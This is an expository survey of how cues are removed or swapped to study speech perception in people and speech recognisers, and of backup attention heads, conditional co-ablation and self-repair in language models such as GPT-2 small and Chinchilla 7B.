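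Wood used this test in 1974 to study place of articulation and pitch. Mullennix and Pisoni (1990), in *Stimulus variability and processing dependencies in speech perception*, report that Wood found an asymmetric relation between the two. Sharma, Carrell and Kraus (1993), in *A speeded-discrimination task is used to examine processing dependencies*, cite a 1975 paper by Wood for the claim that processing place depends on the earlier processing of pitch, but not the reverse.

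Mullennix and Pisoni tested whether listeners can identify a consonant without processing the speaker's voice. In their first experiment, 72 students classified words by their first consonant ("b" or "p") or by the speaker's voice (a man's or a woman's). In the simplest version, the control condition for the consonant task used "bad" and "pad" in one voice, and the orthogonal condition used both words in both voices. From the control to the orthogonal condition, the average time to identify the consonant rose from 501.7 to 560.1 ms, an interference of 58.4 ms, and the time to identify the voice rose from 470.7 to 494.2 ms, an interference of 23.5 ms.

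Other groups of students heard more words and more speakers in the orthogonal condition:

| Words and speakers | Interference with consonant task | Interference with voice task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 words, 2 speakers | 58.4 ms | 23.5 ms |
| 4 words, 4 speakers | 94.0 ms | 77.0 ms |
| 8 words, 8 speakers | 116.6 ms | 71.2 ms |
| 16 words, 16 speakers | 159.5 ms | 92.0 ms |

Mullennix and Pisoni conclude that listeners process the voice and the consonant at the same time, but part of identifying the consonant has to wait for information about the voice. The interference in both tasks is good evidence that the two processes are not independent.

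The evidence is mixed on whether the consonant depends more on the voice than the voice does on the consonant. The larger orthogonal sets varied the relevant property as well as the irrelevant one, while the control condition always had two sounds. Mullennix and Pisoni therefore ran a second experiment that increased the number of words and the number of speakers separately. Compared with the control condition, 16 words in two voices slowed the consonant task by 127 ms, but two words in 16 voices slowed it by only 31 ms. Much of the 159.5 ms in the first experiment probably came from the variety of words rather than from the voices the students were trying to ignore.

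The asymmetry also disappeared in the second experiment's simplest comparison, which used two words and two speakers. Interference averaged 27 ms for the consonant and 29 ms for the voice across the groups that did each task. The first experiment's correlated condition does support an asymmetry, because it sped up the consonant task by an average of 27 ms and the voice task by only 3 ms. But this could also happen if the voices were easier to tell apart than the consonants. Mullennix and Pisoni found no significant difference in reaction times between the two control conditions, although the voice task was slightly faster in all four groups.

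Speeded classification can detect effects that cue removal would miss. The students gave the right answer more than 96% of the time in every condition of the first experiment, so error counts would have revealed little of the interference. The method also uses complete, natural words, so listeners do not have to judge unfamiliar altered sounds.

A change of voice slowed the consonant task even though the voice gave no information about the consonant. This delay does not show which cues determine the answer, or whether listeners could manage without them. It might occur because a sudden change of voice is distracting, rather than because identifying the consonant requires information about the speaker. Mullennix and Pisoni add that their listeners had little practice. With enough training, people might learn to ignore the voice, in which case the interference would reflect how they normally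 listen to speech rather than a fixed limit on their ability.

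## Silencing and swapping cues in speech recognition models

When an experimenter removes one cue, a human listener may rely on another, but the experimenter can only infer this from the listener's answers. Speech recognisers, programs that turn recorded speech into text, allow more direct tests. Researchers can silence part of the recording, change the words the program has already written, or replace the output of one of its components.

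### The spelling of French plurals

In French, "livre" (book) and "livres" (books) sound the same. A listener can tell them apart by the word before, because "le" and "les", the singular and plural forms of "the", sound different. A recogniser therefore needs the cue word "les" to spell the last word of "Elle a perdu les livres" ("She lost the books"). Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, collected 1,000 recordings with such a homophone as the target word. They tested five recognisers and used only recordings in which all five transcribed both the cue and the target correctly.

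Two of the recognisers are encoder-only. In these, the encoder, a stack of transformer layers, converts the audio into a vector for each short stretch of sound (a frame), and the recogniser derives the letters directly from these vectors. The other three are versions of Whisper, which also has a decoder that writes the text one token at a time, using the encoder's vectors and the tokens it has already written.

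Mohebbi and colleagues silenced the cue word in the audio, replaced it with an "unknown" token in the decoder's text, or did both. They then measured how far the probability of the correct target word fell.

They published the average effects as a chart without figures, so the table gives only their rough size.

| Condition | Whisper models | Encoder-only models |
|---|---|---|
| Cue silenced in the audio | little effect | large effect |
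| Cue blanked in the decoder's text | large effect | no decoder |
| Both | about the same as blanking alone | no decoder |

The result in the top row measures only the direct effect of the cue word's sound on the target. When Mohebbi and colleagues silenced "les", they left the decoder's text unchanged, so the decoder still had the word in writing. In normal use, Whisper writes "les" because of how it sounds, and the written word then influences the spelling of "livres". The result therefore does not show that Whisper ignores the sound of the cue word. Measuring the total effect would require letting Whisper transcribe the silenced recording from the beginning.

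The encoder-only models have no written text to use in place of the cue, so silencing the cue measures its total effect. Comparing the two kinds of recogniser therefore partly means comparing a direct effect with a total one.

Removing both the sound of the cue and its text did about as much damage as blanking the text alone, so the interaction was close to zero. If the sound could compensate for missing text, removing both would have done more damage. The sound seems to influence the target almost entirely through the written cue, although averages over many recordings could hide a weak compensating effect.

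The large effect of blanking is harder to interpret, because an "unknown" token in the middle of a sentence is unusual input for Whisper, and Mohebbi and colleagues did not blank any other word for comparison. But they found the same pattern with a different method, which removes what the target's vector takes from the cue in a single layer and measures how much the vector changes. In the largest Whisper model they tested, the written cue mattered a great deal in the decoder, while the spoken cue mattered little in most of the encoder.

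They concluded that Whisper uses context mainly in its decoder rather than its encoder. A later study of a larger version, *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025), qualifies this. The researchers generated 700 spoken sentences in which an unexpected word sounds like an expected one, such as "white lice" where the context suggests "white rice". Whisper-large-v3 transcribed the expected word instead in 153 of them. Glazer and colleagues report that this bias arises within the encoder and can override the sound.

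The decoder probably also contributes. Qwen2-Audio, which combines the same encoder with a language model, made such errors in 251 sentences. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they tested different kinds of context and different sizes of model. Mohebbi and colleagues had already found that larger Whisper encoders carry more information about whether the target is singular or plural.

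### "Thim packet" and "thim leaflet"

English speakers often pronounce "thin packet" as "thim packet". They close their lips for the "p", and if they do so early, the "n" becomes an "m". Linguists call this place assimilation. The "n" does not become an "m" before "leaflet", because speakers make an "l" with the tongue. Listeners compensate for assimilation without noticing, and do so more readily when the next sound could have caused the change.

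Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models*, tested whether Wav2Vec2, an encoder-only recogniser, uses the next sound to restore a changed consonant. A speaker recorded sentences, deliberately mispronouncing the last consonant of one word in each. The next sound could explain the change in 48 sentences but not in another 48. Wav2Vec2 restored the original consonant more often when the next sound could explain the change, but it still did so in about 40% of the other sentences.

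Part of the reason may be that "thim" is not an English word. Wav2Vec2 restored the original much less often when the altered word was also a real word, such as "rum" for "run". The meaning of the preceding sentence made no difference, although it helps people in such cases.

The importance of the next sound varied from word to word. Each pair of words appeared in three different sentences, with these results:

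| Spoken words | Can the next sound explain the "m"? | Transcription of the altered word |
|---|---|---|
| "cleam pan" | yes | clean, clean, clean |
| "cleam spoon" | no | clean, clean, clean |
| "thim packet" | yes | thin, thin, thim |
| "thim leaflet" | no | thim, thin, then |
| "tam belt" | yes | tam, tam, tam |
| "tam shirt" | no | tam's, tam, tamd |

Replacing "pan" with "spoon" removes the "p" that explains the "m" in "cleam", but Wav2Vec2 still transcribes the word as "clean". The next sound could still matter, because another cue, such as "cleam" not being a word, may be enough by itself to produce "clean".

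To find out how the next sound influences the transcription, Pouw and colleagues chose recordings of "thim packet", which Wav2Vec2 transcribed as "thin packet", and "thim leaflet", which it transcribed as spoken. They ran the model on both and saved the output of every attention head and MLP. Then they reran the model on "thim leaflet", replacing one component's output at a time with its output from "thim packet", and checked whether the transcribed "m" changed to "n". They made these swaps over different parts of the recording, from a single frame to a whole word.

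The decisive cue was the first sound of the next word. In layers 1 to 5, replacing an MLP's output for the "l" of "leaflet" with its output for the "p" of "packet" made "n" much more probable. Replacing the output for the whole word had no larger effect, and replacing it for a single frame was not enough. In layers 6 to 12, replacing an MLP's output made "n" more probable only at "thim" itself, which suggests that the information about the "p" had already reached that word.

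Two attention heads, one in layer 4 and one in layer 5, seem to carry the cue from the "l" or "p" to "thim". Replacing either head's output at "thim" was enough to change the "m" to "n". Replacing only what the heads take from the "l" or "p" had a similar effect.

Pouw and colleagues note that they tested components only one at a time and that future work should measure the interactions between them. Their swaps are a form of denoising, so they can show that a head is sufficient to change the letter, but not that the head is necessary for Wav2Vec2 to write "thin packet". The two heads may substitute for each other, or the later one may pass on what the earlier one provides.

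In several other pairs of recordings, the MLPs behaved the same way but different heads were important. The evidence that the next sound matters is therefore stronger than the evidence about which heads carry it. The evidence about the sound is also limited, because the pairs were chosen for having different transcriptions and "thim leaflet" kept its "m" in only one of three sentences.

Later research suggests that this ability does not extend to every kind of context. In tone languages, the pitch of one syllable affects the pitch of its neighbours, and listeners allow for this. *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models* (2026) reports that the same type of model made no such adjustment before it was trained to transcribe speech, and afterwards made only a weak one, unlike that of human listeners. This study used classifiers trained on the model's internal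 activity instead of examining its transcriptions, so its result is not directly comparable with the earlier one.

### Scoring every part of the sound

Researchers can use feature attribution to search for cues without choosing them in advance. It scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. *Echoes of Phonetics* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2025) applied it to an English recogniser by masking random parts of each recording 20,000 times, with a 50% chance of masking each part. A part's score therefore reflects its influence across many combinations of masked parts, somewhat like a Shapley value.

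Fucci and colleagues kept the highest-scoring 3% of points in each recording and checked whether these included the cues that people use. For vowels, they usually included the two lowest formants:

| Formant | Included for men | Included for women |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 71.4% | 64.8% |
| F2 | 73.7% | 72.4% |
| F3 | 46.5% | 47.2% |
| F4 | 28.9% | 29.1% |

For consonants, Fucci and colleagues checked whether the highest-scoring points included the frequency at which each sound is strongest. They did about 75% of the time for "sh", which has a clear peak, but 20% of the time for "f" spoken by men and 8% for "f" spoken by women. Fucci and colleagues suggest that the recogniser uses other cues when the main one is weak. An average score for each part cannot test this, because it does not show which cues can replace which others.

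Redundancy may also make attribution scores unreliable. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, trained nine copies of a model on the same data with different random starting points. The tasks were to identify the speaker, the speaker's gender, or the meaning of a spoken command. The copies were at least 99% accurate and almost always gave the same answers. But even with the most reliable attribution method, the highest-scoring 20% of the input in one copy usually overlapped by less than half with the highest-scoring 20% in another.

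Agreement was much better when Shen and colleagues removed whole words from the spoken commands. A command often depends on particular words, whereas cues to a speaker's identity are spread throughout the recording. They think that removing a tiny part of such a recording has an effect too small and noisy to measure reliably. They assume that all the copies use similar cues. But if several cues are each sufficient, different copies could learn to use different ones and still be equally accurate, so some of the disagreement would reflect real differences between the copies.

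Overall accuracy can also hide how a recogniser uses a cue. *You Sound a Little Tense* (2025) examines vowel length, which helps listeners distinguish pairs such as "sheep" and "ship". It found that people learning English understood some synthetic speaking styles better than others, while Whisper's word error rates differed by no more than 3% between styles. It concludes that Whisper does not use vowel length as people do. However, confusions between the two vowels made up 71% of Whisper's errors on the target words in the basic style and less than 37% in the others, so vowel length could still affect which mistakes Whisper makes.

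### Encoded, perceived and used

If removing a cue has no effect, another cue may have replaced it, or the model may never have used it. Li, Dong and Vesal (*Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?*, 2026) separate several reasons why a model might not use a cue. They tested seven audio-language models, which answer questions about recordings, on speech from people who had put a hand in warm or painfully cold water. The speakers read neutral sentences aloud and said how much pain they felt.

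When the speakers stated their pain, the models distinguished pain from no pain with 89% to 99.7% accuracy. With the neutral sentences, where only the voice could reveal pain, all seven were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Li and colleagues then investigated where the information was lost:

- **Encoded:** They trained classifiers on the internal activity of one model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. A classifier using an early layer detected pain in the neutral sentences with 74.1% accuracy, compared with 49.8% for the model's own answers. Accuracy declined in later layers.
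- **Perceived:** They created pairs of recordings that differed greatly in one property and asked which was, for example, higher in pitch. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly every time for pitch and 96% of the time for loudness. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 60% and 52%, not significantly better than guessing.
- **Used:** They gave the models measurements of pitch, loudness and other properties as text. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had to choose which of two recordings by the same speaker expressed more pain, its accuracy rose from 52.4% to 82.2%. With the measurements alone and no audio, it reached 89.4%.

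Removing the signs of pain from the voice would therefore have little effect on either model, but for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro can detect large differences in pitch and loudness but does not use them to judge pain. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B cannot reliably report these differences, although its last layers still contain information about pitch.

A classifier can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. The prompt also explained what each written measurement meant, so the improvement from including the measurements is hard to attribute to the values alone. The improvement was largest when the models compared two recordings by the same speaker, and it disappeared when they judged a single recording.

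### Removing two cues together

A literature search in October 2026 found no study that removes two cues to the same speech sound, separately and together, from a speech recogniser's input. So nobody seems to have used this method to test whether recognisers trade voice onset time against the first formant, as people do.

The closest experiment concerns turn-taking, which means predicting when a speaker is about to stop and let someone else reply. Earlier studies flattened either the pitch or the loudness of speech and found that a turn-taking model still performed fairly well. O'Connor Russell, Charuau and Harte (2026), in *The Role of Prosodic and Lexical Cues in Turn-Taking*, point out that the model might have relied on whichever cue remained. They therefore flattened both together, and also replaced the words with noise that kept the original pitch and loudness.

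The table shows how accurately a model trained on normal speech distinguished the end of a turn from the middle of one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Pitch and loudness | Words intact | Words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 85% | 60% |
| Pitch flattened | 76% | 58% |
| Loudness flattened | 71% | 58% |
| Both flattened | 68% | not tested |

With the words intact, flattening pitch lowers the score by 9 points and flattening loudness lowers it by 14, but flattening both lowers it by only 17. The interaction is 85 − 76 − 71 + 68 = 6 points. This is synergy, so the results do not support the suspicion that each cue was making up for the loss of the other. However, flattened speech is unlike the model's training data, and one alteration may already cause much of the disruption that the other would. In models retrained on the altered speech, the interaction is too small to distinguish from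 variation between training runs.

With the words removed, flattening either cue lowers the score by only 2 points, from 60 to 58. If flattening both would reduce the model to guessing, with a score of 50, the interaction is 60 − 58 − 58 + 50 = −6 points, so the same two cues look redundant. These scores vary by about 2 points between training runs, but the interaction also changes sign on the study's other measure of accuracy, from 5 to −5.

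O'Connor Russell and colleagues conclude that the model can use either the words or the pitch and loudness when the other is missing. The scores support this, since the model does better than guessing both without variation in pitch and loudness (68%) and without the words (60%). But neither cue fully replaces the other, because these scores are 17 and 25 points lower than the score with both.

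## Backup attention heads in GPT-2 small

Pouw and colleagues could not tell whether the two attention heads they found in Wav2Vec2 substitute for each other, because they replaced components one at a time. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) removed several heads in GPT-2 small together and found backup heads that take over their function. They were studying how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

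### The task and the circuit

In the indirect object identification task, each sentence mentions two people, one of them twice, and the right answer is the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the other. The model gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

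The circuit they found has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and works in three steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared, and where.
2. S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues suggest that these heads make the model less confident, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

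Wang and colleagues traced the circuit backwards from the output with path patching, starting with each head's direct effect on the logits. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero) raised the logit difference most. To check that these three heads copy names, they calculated what each would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five tokens the head promoted most more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

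If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, as the circuit implies, then repeating the other name too should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model then ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead did not increase errors, so the extra length was not the cause.

### Removing the name movers

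Wang and colleagues removed a head by replacing its output with the head's average output over sentences from the same template that mention three different people. This average preserves information about the sentence's grammar but not about which name is the answer. An average over the original sentences would also have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice, which the model needs for the task.

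When they removed all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated the path patching on the damaged model and found other heads that now raised the logit difference directly. They called the eight strongest of these backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, while the others attended to both names or mainly to "John".

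*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures how much the name movers' direct effects overstate the damage from removing them. It uses a single template, on which the intact model's logit difference averages 2.57, and sets the removed heads to zero.

| | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution of the 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Direct contribution of the 8 backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
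| Direct contribution of the other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

(The heads' contributions do not add up to the bottom row because other parts of the model, such as the MLPs, also contribute.)

Removing the name movers would have left a logit difference of 0.05 if nothing else had changed. Instead, the logit difference fell by only 0.28, about a ninth of the name movers' direct contribution. The eight backups added 1.11, about half of the recovery, and the other 133 heads, which include the negative name movers, added 1.17. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) examines how later heads in this circuit respond when the strength of the intervention on two of the name movers varies.

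The backups resemble a preempted cause, although they are not completely inactive while the name movers work. To test whether the backups' response matters, the experimenters removed the name movers and held the backups at their outputs from the normal run. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This drop was only half of what the backups had added, possibly because heads in later layers also made up for part of the loss.

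An ordinary ablation would not have singled out the name movers. Their direct effects are large, but removing them one at a time lowers the logit difference by a total of only 0.30:

| Removed heads | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Even removing the three name movers together does not reveal the redundancy, because the joint effect almost exactly equals the sum of the single effects. The redundancy appears only when the researcher also removes the backups. Treating each group as one component gives an interaction of 0.28 + 0.30 − 1.30 = −0.72. With all 11 heads removed, about half the logit difference remains and the model still chooses the right name 71% of the time, so other components must also contribute.

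Wang and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in the MLPs. The model still performed well when they removed any single MLP except the first, but it could not do the task when they removed all of them except the first. This could be due to redundancy or to many small effects adding up.

### Three tests of a circuit

The backups show that a circuit can perform a task without containing everything that the model can use for it. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed three tests. In the notation used earlier, with v as the average logit difference, N as all the model's heads and C as the circuit, they are:

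- **Faithfulness:** v(C) should be close to v(N).
- **Completeness:** for every set K of heads in the circuit, v(C without K) should be close to v(N without K).
- **Minimality:** for every head in the circuit, there should be some set K such that removing the head makes a clear difference once K is gone.

Suppose three heads can each supply the right name alone, and a proposed circuit includes only two of them. The circuit is faithful, because either head is enough. If a researcher removes one of its heads, both the circuit and the model still give the right answer, so the researcher can't tell that the circuit is missing a head. If the researcher removes both, the circuit fails, but the model still gives the right answer by using the third head. Testing for completeness therefore requires removing sets of heads. Testing for minimality does too, because removing any one of the three heads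 makes no difference until the other two are gone.

The 26-head circuit was fairly faithful, with a logit difference 0.46 below the full model's 3.56. Every head also passed the minimality test, though for some heads the largest difference Wang and colleagues found was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

Completeness was harder to test, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole classes of heads (such as the name movers), and sets that a search algorithm built one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The gap was small for the random sets and the classes, but the search found sets with gaps up to 3.09, or 87% of the full logit difference. The circuit therefore fails the completeness test as they defined it. The sets with the largest gaps usually mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not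 explain them.

They also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backups and the negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, which made it more faithful than the 26-head circuit. When they removed the same random sets or whole classes of heads from both the model and the simpler circuit, however, the model did much better. A researcher who tested only faithfulness would therefore have preferred the less complete circuit. But the search found similarly large gaps for both circuits, so adding the known backups only partly solved the problem.

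### Conditional co-ablation

Wang and colleagues found the backups by analysing the damaged model again. Conditional co-ablation (CoAx), which *Conditional Co-Ablation* introduced in July 2026, turns this idea into a general procedure. The researcher supplies a primary set P, such as the name movers, and CoAx ranks every other head u by how much its ablation effect grows once P is gone:

growth of u = [v(N without P) − v(N without P and u)] − [v(N) − v(N without u)]

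The first bracket is the effect of removing u from the damaged model, and the second is the effect of removing it from the intact model. If P is treated as one component, the difference equals −I(P, u), the interaction with its sign reversed. A head that is redundant with the primary set therefore has positive growth.

Suppose head A adds 2 to the logit difference, head B is a backup that adds 2 only when A does not, and head X does nothing.

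| Removed heads | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| A | 2 |
| B | 2 |
| X | 2 |
| A and B | 0 |
| A and X | 2 |

All three heads have a single effect of zero. With A as the primary set, the growth of B is (2 − 0) − (2 − 2) = 2, and the growth of X is (2 − 2) − (2 − 2) = 0.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that B and X can have the same activity in the intact model, the same gradient, and the same single effect. In that case, no score based only on these measurements can distinguish them. Real backups are easier to find because they usually show some activity or effect before the name movers are removed.

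B's growth does not show whether B was dormant, because B would grow just as much if A and B formed an OR gate. Holding B at its normal output after removing A would distinguish the two cases, as in the earlier test for preemption.

CoAx measures changes in the logits of the whole vocabulary, not just the two names. For each ablation, it calculates how much each token's logit changes relative to the average change, squares this, and weights it by the intact model's probability for that token. It then applies the growth formula to the resulting sizes. Squaring removes the direction of the change, so a head can score highly whether removing it from the damaged model hurts or helps the right answer.

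The procedure needs relatively few ablations because it treats the primary set as one block. Testing the 141 heads other than the name movers takes 283 ablations, each run on the same 96 sentences. Pairing every candidate with each name mover separately would take 567 and would miss interactions that involve two or more name movers at once.

### How well CoAx finds the backups

The experimenters gave CoAx the three name movers and scored how highly it ranked the eight documented backups. They used ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one averages 0.5.

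| Heads ranked by | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based estimate on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head after the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect (CoAx) | 0.941 |

(An earlier version of the paper gave 0.815 for the best method using the intact model.)

The third row shows why CoAx subtracts a head's effect in the intact model. A head that matters both with and without the name movers has a large effect after they are removed, but it is not a backup. CoAx did at least as well when it ablated heads with averages or values from other sentences instead of zeros.

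A score of 0.941 still allows many errors among the top-ranked heads, because only 8 of the 141 candidates are backups. CoAx's top eight heads include four of the backups, and its top 20 include about six.

The ranking depends on removing the right heads. The experimenters generated 5,000 random sets of three heads and chose the 16 that most closely matched the name movers in depth, in the damage from removing them, and in the resulting change in the output. When they used these as the primary sets instead of the name movers, the ROC-AUC averaged about 0.40, worse than chance. So CoAx doesn't simply find heads that become important after any damage of this size.

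But other methods find the backups nearly as well or better without removing anything. Ranking heads by how closely their output size varies with the name movers' output size scores 0.93, and ranking them by how strongly they attend to the right name scores 0.96. Like CoAx, these methods use knowledge of the name movers or the task, whereas the intact-model methods in the table do not use information about which heads are primary. Taking the difference between the best gradient-based estimate before and after removing the name movers raised its score from 0.665 to 0.938. Most of CoAx's advantage therefore comes from comparing the model before and after removal, not from how it measures an effect.

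### Completing the circuit

The experimenters next added CoAx's top eight heads to a circuit without backups. They compared how much removing the name movers lowered the logit difference in the circuit and in the full model, and called the gap between the two its incompleteness. Adding the heads reduced this gap from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding eight random heads left it at 0.50. With the documented backups it was 0.30. (The earlier version reported a reduction from 0.75 to 0.21.)

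This test is much weaker than the completeness test Wang and colleagues proposed, because it removes only one set of heads, the name movers. It does not show whether CoAx would close the gaps of up to 3.09 that their search found. A small gap also does not prove that the added heads are the right ones. Ranking heads by their effect after the name movers are removed, without subtracting each head's effect in the intact model, produced an even smaller gap of 0.18, but only one of the top eight heads in that ranking is a documented backup.

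To check whether CoAx had found the right heads, the experimenters removed the name movers together with either CoAx's eight heads or the eight documented backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes the results as closely matched, but the logit differences were 0.99 apart on average, compared with 1.24 when eight random heads replaced CoAx's. The model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary matched better, with a divergence of 0.17 for CoAx's heads and 0.47 for random ones.

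There is stronger evidence that CoAx's heads help the model recover. Holding them at their normal outputs after removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads and 0.57 for the documented backups. Four of the eight CoAx heads are not on the documented list, so that list may omit heads that compensate.

### Limits of the method

The documented backup heads are an imperfect standard for judging CoAx because Wang and colleagues also used ablation to identify them. They chose the heads with the largest direct effects after removing the name movers, and CoAx looks for heads whose effects grow after the same removal. Some of the agreement between their results therefore comes from the similarity of the two methods.

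The experimenters addressed this by making a second list without removing any heads. They selected heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little to the intact model's answer. Three of the five heads on the list are documented backups. CoAx scored 0.983 on this list, and single ablation scored 0.444. CoAx's score is good evidence that it does not merely reproduce the original definition. The comparison with single ablation is less informative, because the experimenters selected heads that contribute little in the intact model.

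CoAx also requires the researcher to know some, though not all, of the primary set. Supplying just one of the three name movers gave a score of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the full set lowered the score to 0.74. In GPT-2 small, the name movers are easy to identify because they write strongly to the logits. A component that acts mainly through later components would not stand out in this way.

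Choosing the primary set is even harder when components are simultaneously redundant. CoAx could find one of the two redundant neurons in Mueller's example if the researcher supplied the other, but ablating either neuron alone gives the researcher no clue where to start. Using each head in GPT-2 small in turn as the primary set would mean testing every pair of heads, and would still miss a group of three in which any one head is enough.

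Only this task in GPT-2 small has a list of documented backups, so tests elsewhere use indirect measures. The experimenters ran 12 tests on four types of head in GPT-2 small to see whether CoAx's scores predicted how much each head contributed to recovery. The correlation was positive in 11 tests but averaged only 0.12.

They also tested eight other models on repeating random sequences of tokens. In each model they removed the four heads most responsible for this behaviour and the ten heads CoAx ranked highest. In all eight models, this did more damage than removing the same four heads with ten random ones. But the best gradient-based method, applied to the intact models, did about as well on average. Its choices did 6.9 times as much damage as the random ones, compared with 6.7 times for CoAx. In this test, CoAx therefore didn't have the large advantage over intact-model methods that it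 had in GPT-2 small.

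## Self-repair in larger language models: compensation or constant opposition

The backup heads in GPT-2 small were found in one small model on one kind of sentence. Researchers have since found a similar pattern in larger models, which they call self-repair. After an ablation, later components change in a way that restores part of what the model lost. Researchers disagree about whether these components take over the missing function or were counteracting the removed component all along and stop once it is gone.

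### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as the name of a baseball player followed by "professionally plays the sport of". They measured the importance of each attention block and each MLP in two ways, both based on the logit of the token that the intact model ranked highest:

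- **Direct effect:** They converted the block's output alone into logits and recorded how much it added to that token.
- **Total effect:** They replaced the block's output with its output on a different prompt, ran the rest of the model, and recorded how far the token's logit fell.

Removing a block takes away its own contribution and can also disrupt later blocks, so the total effect should usually be at least as large as the direct effect. But the total effect was smaller for most prompts and layers. The two effects were only weakly correlated, except in the late layers.

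To explain the gap, McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention block at a time and recalculated the direct effect of every later block. In their examples, the attention block in layer 20 contributed much more when an earlier one was ablated, while other attention blocks hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace lost ones. They also found that some late MLPs lower the logit of the leading token in the intact model, which they call erasure. These MLPs lowered it less after the ablation.

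Together, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit when the ablated block was in the middle layers. Removing a block that directly added 1 to the logit would therefore lower it by only about 0.3. The response was also roughly proportional to the loss, most closely for ablations at layer 23, where a straight line explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the response there came from MLPs erasing less, not from other attention blocks taking over.

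McGrath and colleagues use a simple model to show why the total effect cannot distinguish the two mechanisms. The model's output is the sum of an early component x, which normally contributes 1, and a later component.

| | x | Later component | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, intact | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Erasure, x removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takeover, intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Takeover, x removed | 0 | 1 | 1 |

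In both cases x has a direct effect of 1 and a total effect of 0, and the later component's contribution rises by 1. The cases differ only in what the later component was doing before the ablation.

Takeover is hard to explain as a result of training, because a model in normal use never loses a layer. Wang and colleagues had suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout and still shows self-repair. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally break components, which would favor backup components. Erasure needs no such explanation, because it affects the output of the intact model.

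### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads instead of whole blocks, and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. For each token they calculated

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

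Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair on average. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a head that supported the correct token made the model predict that token more strongly.

Part of the effect comes from layer normalisation rather than from any later head or neuron. Before a transformer converts the residual stream into logits, layer normalisation divides the stream by a number proportional to its overall size. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains.

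Suppose the correct token's logit is 15 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. Removing the head leaves 14.5. If the model then divides by a number about 2% smaller, the logit rises to 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79. The total effect is 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output.

The clearest evidence comes from the last layer of the Pythia models, where the attention block and the MLP work in parallel, so no later component receives a head's output. Heads in this layer still show self-repair, which can only come from the rescaling. Across many layers, Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They call this a rough indication because they had to cap extreme percentages for individual tokens at 0 and 100.

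Rushing and Nanda also found erasure in individual neurons. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Pythia-160M, they removed a head just before the last MLP and, for each token, identified the neuron that did the most to restore the logit. Before the removal, that neuron had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and afterward it lowered it less.

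A few neurons can have a large effect on self-repair. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP often made up for at least a tenth of the removed head's direct effect. But choosing the most responsive neuron after each ablation makes self-repair look more organised than it is. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions, and their effects largely cancelled out. The neurons that responded most also differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

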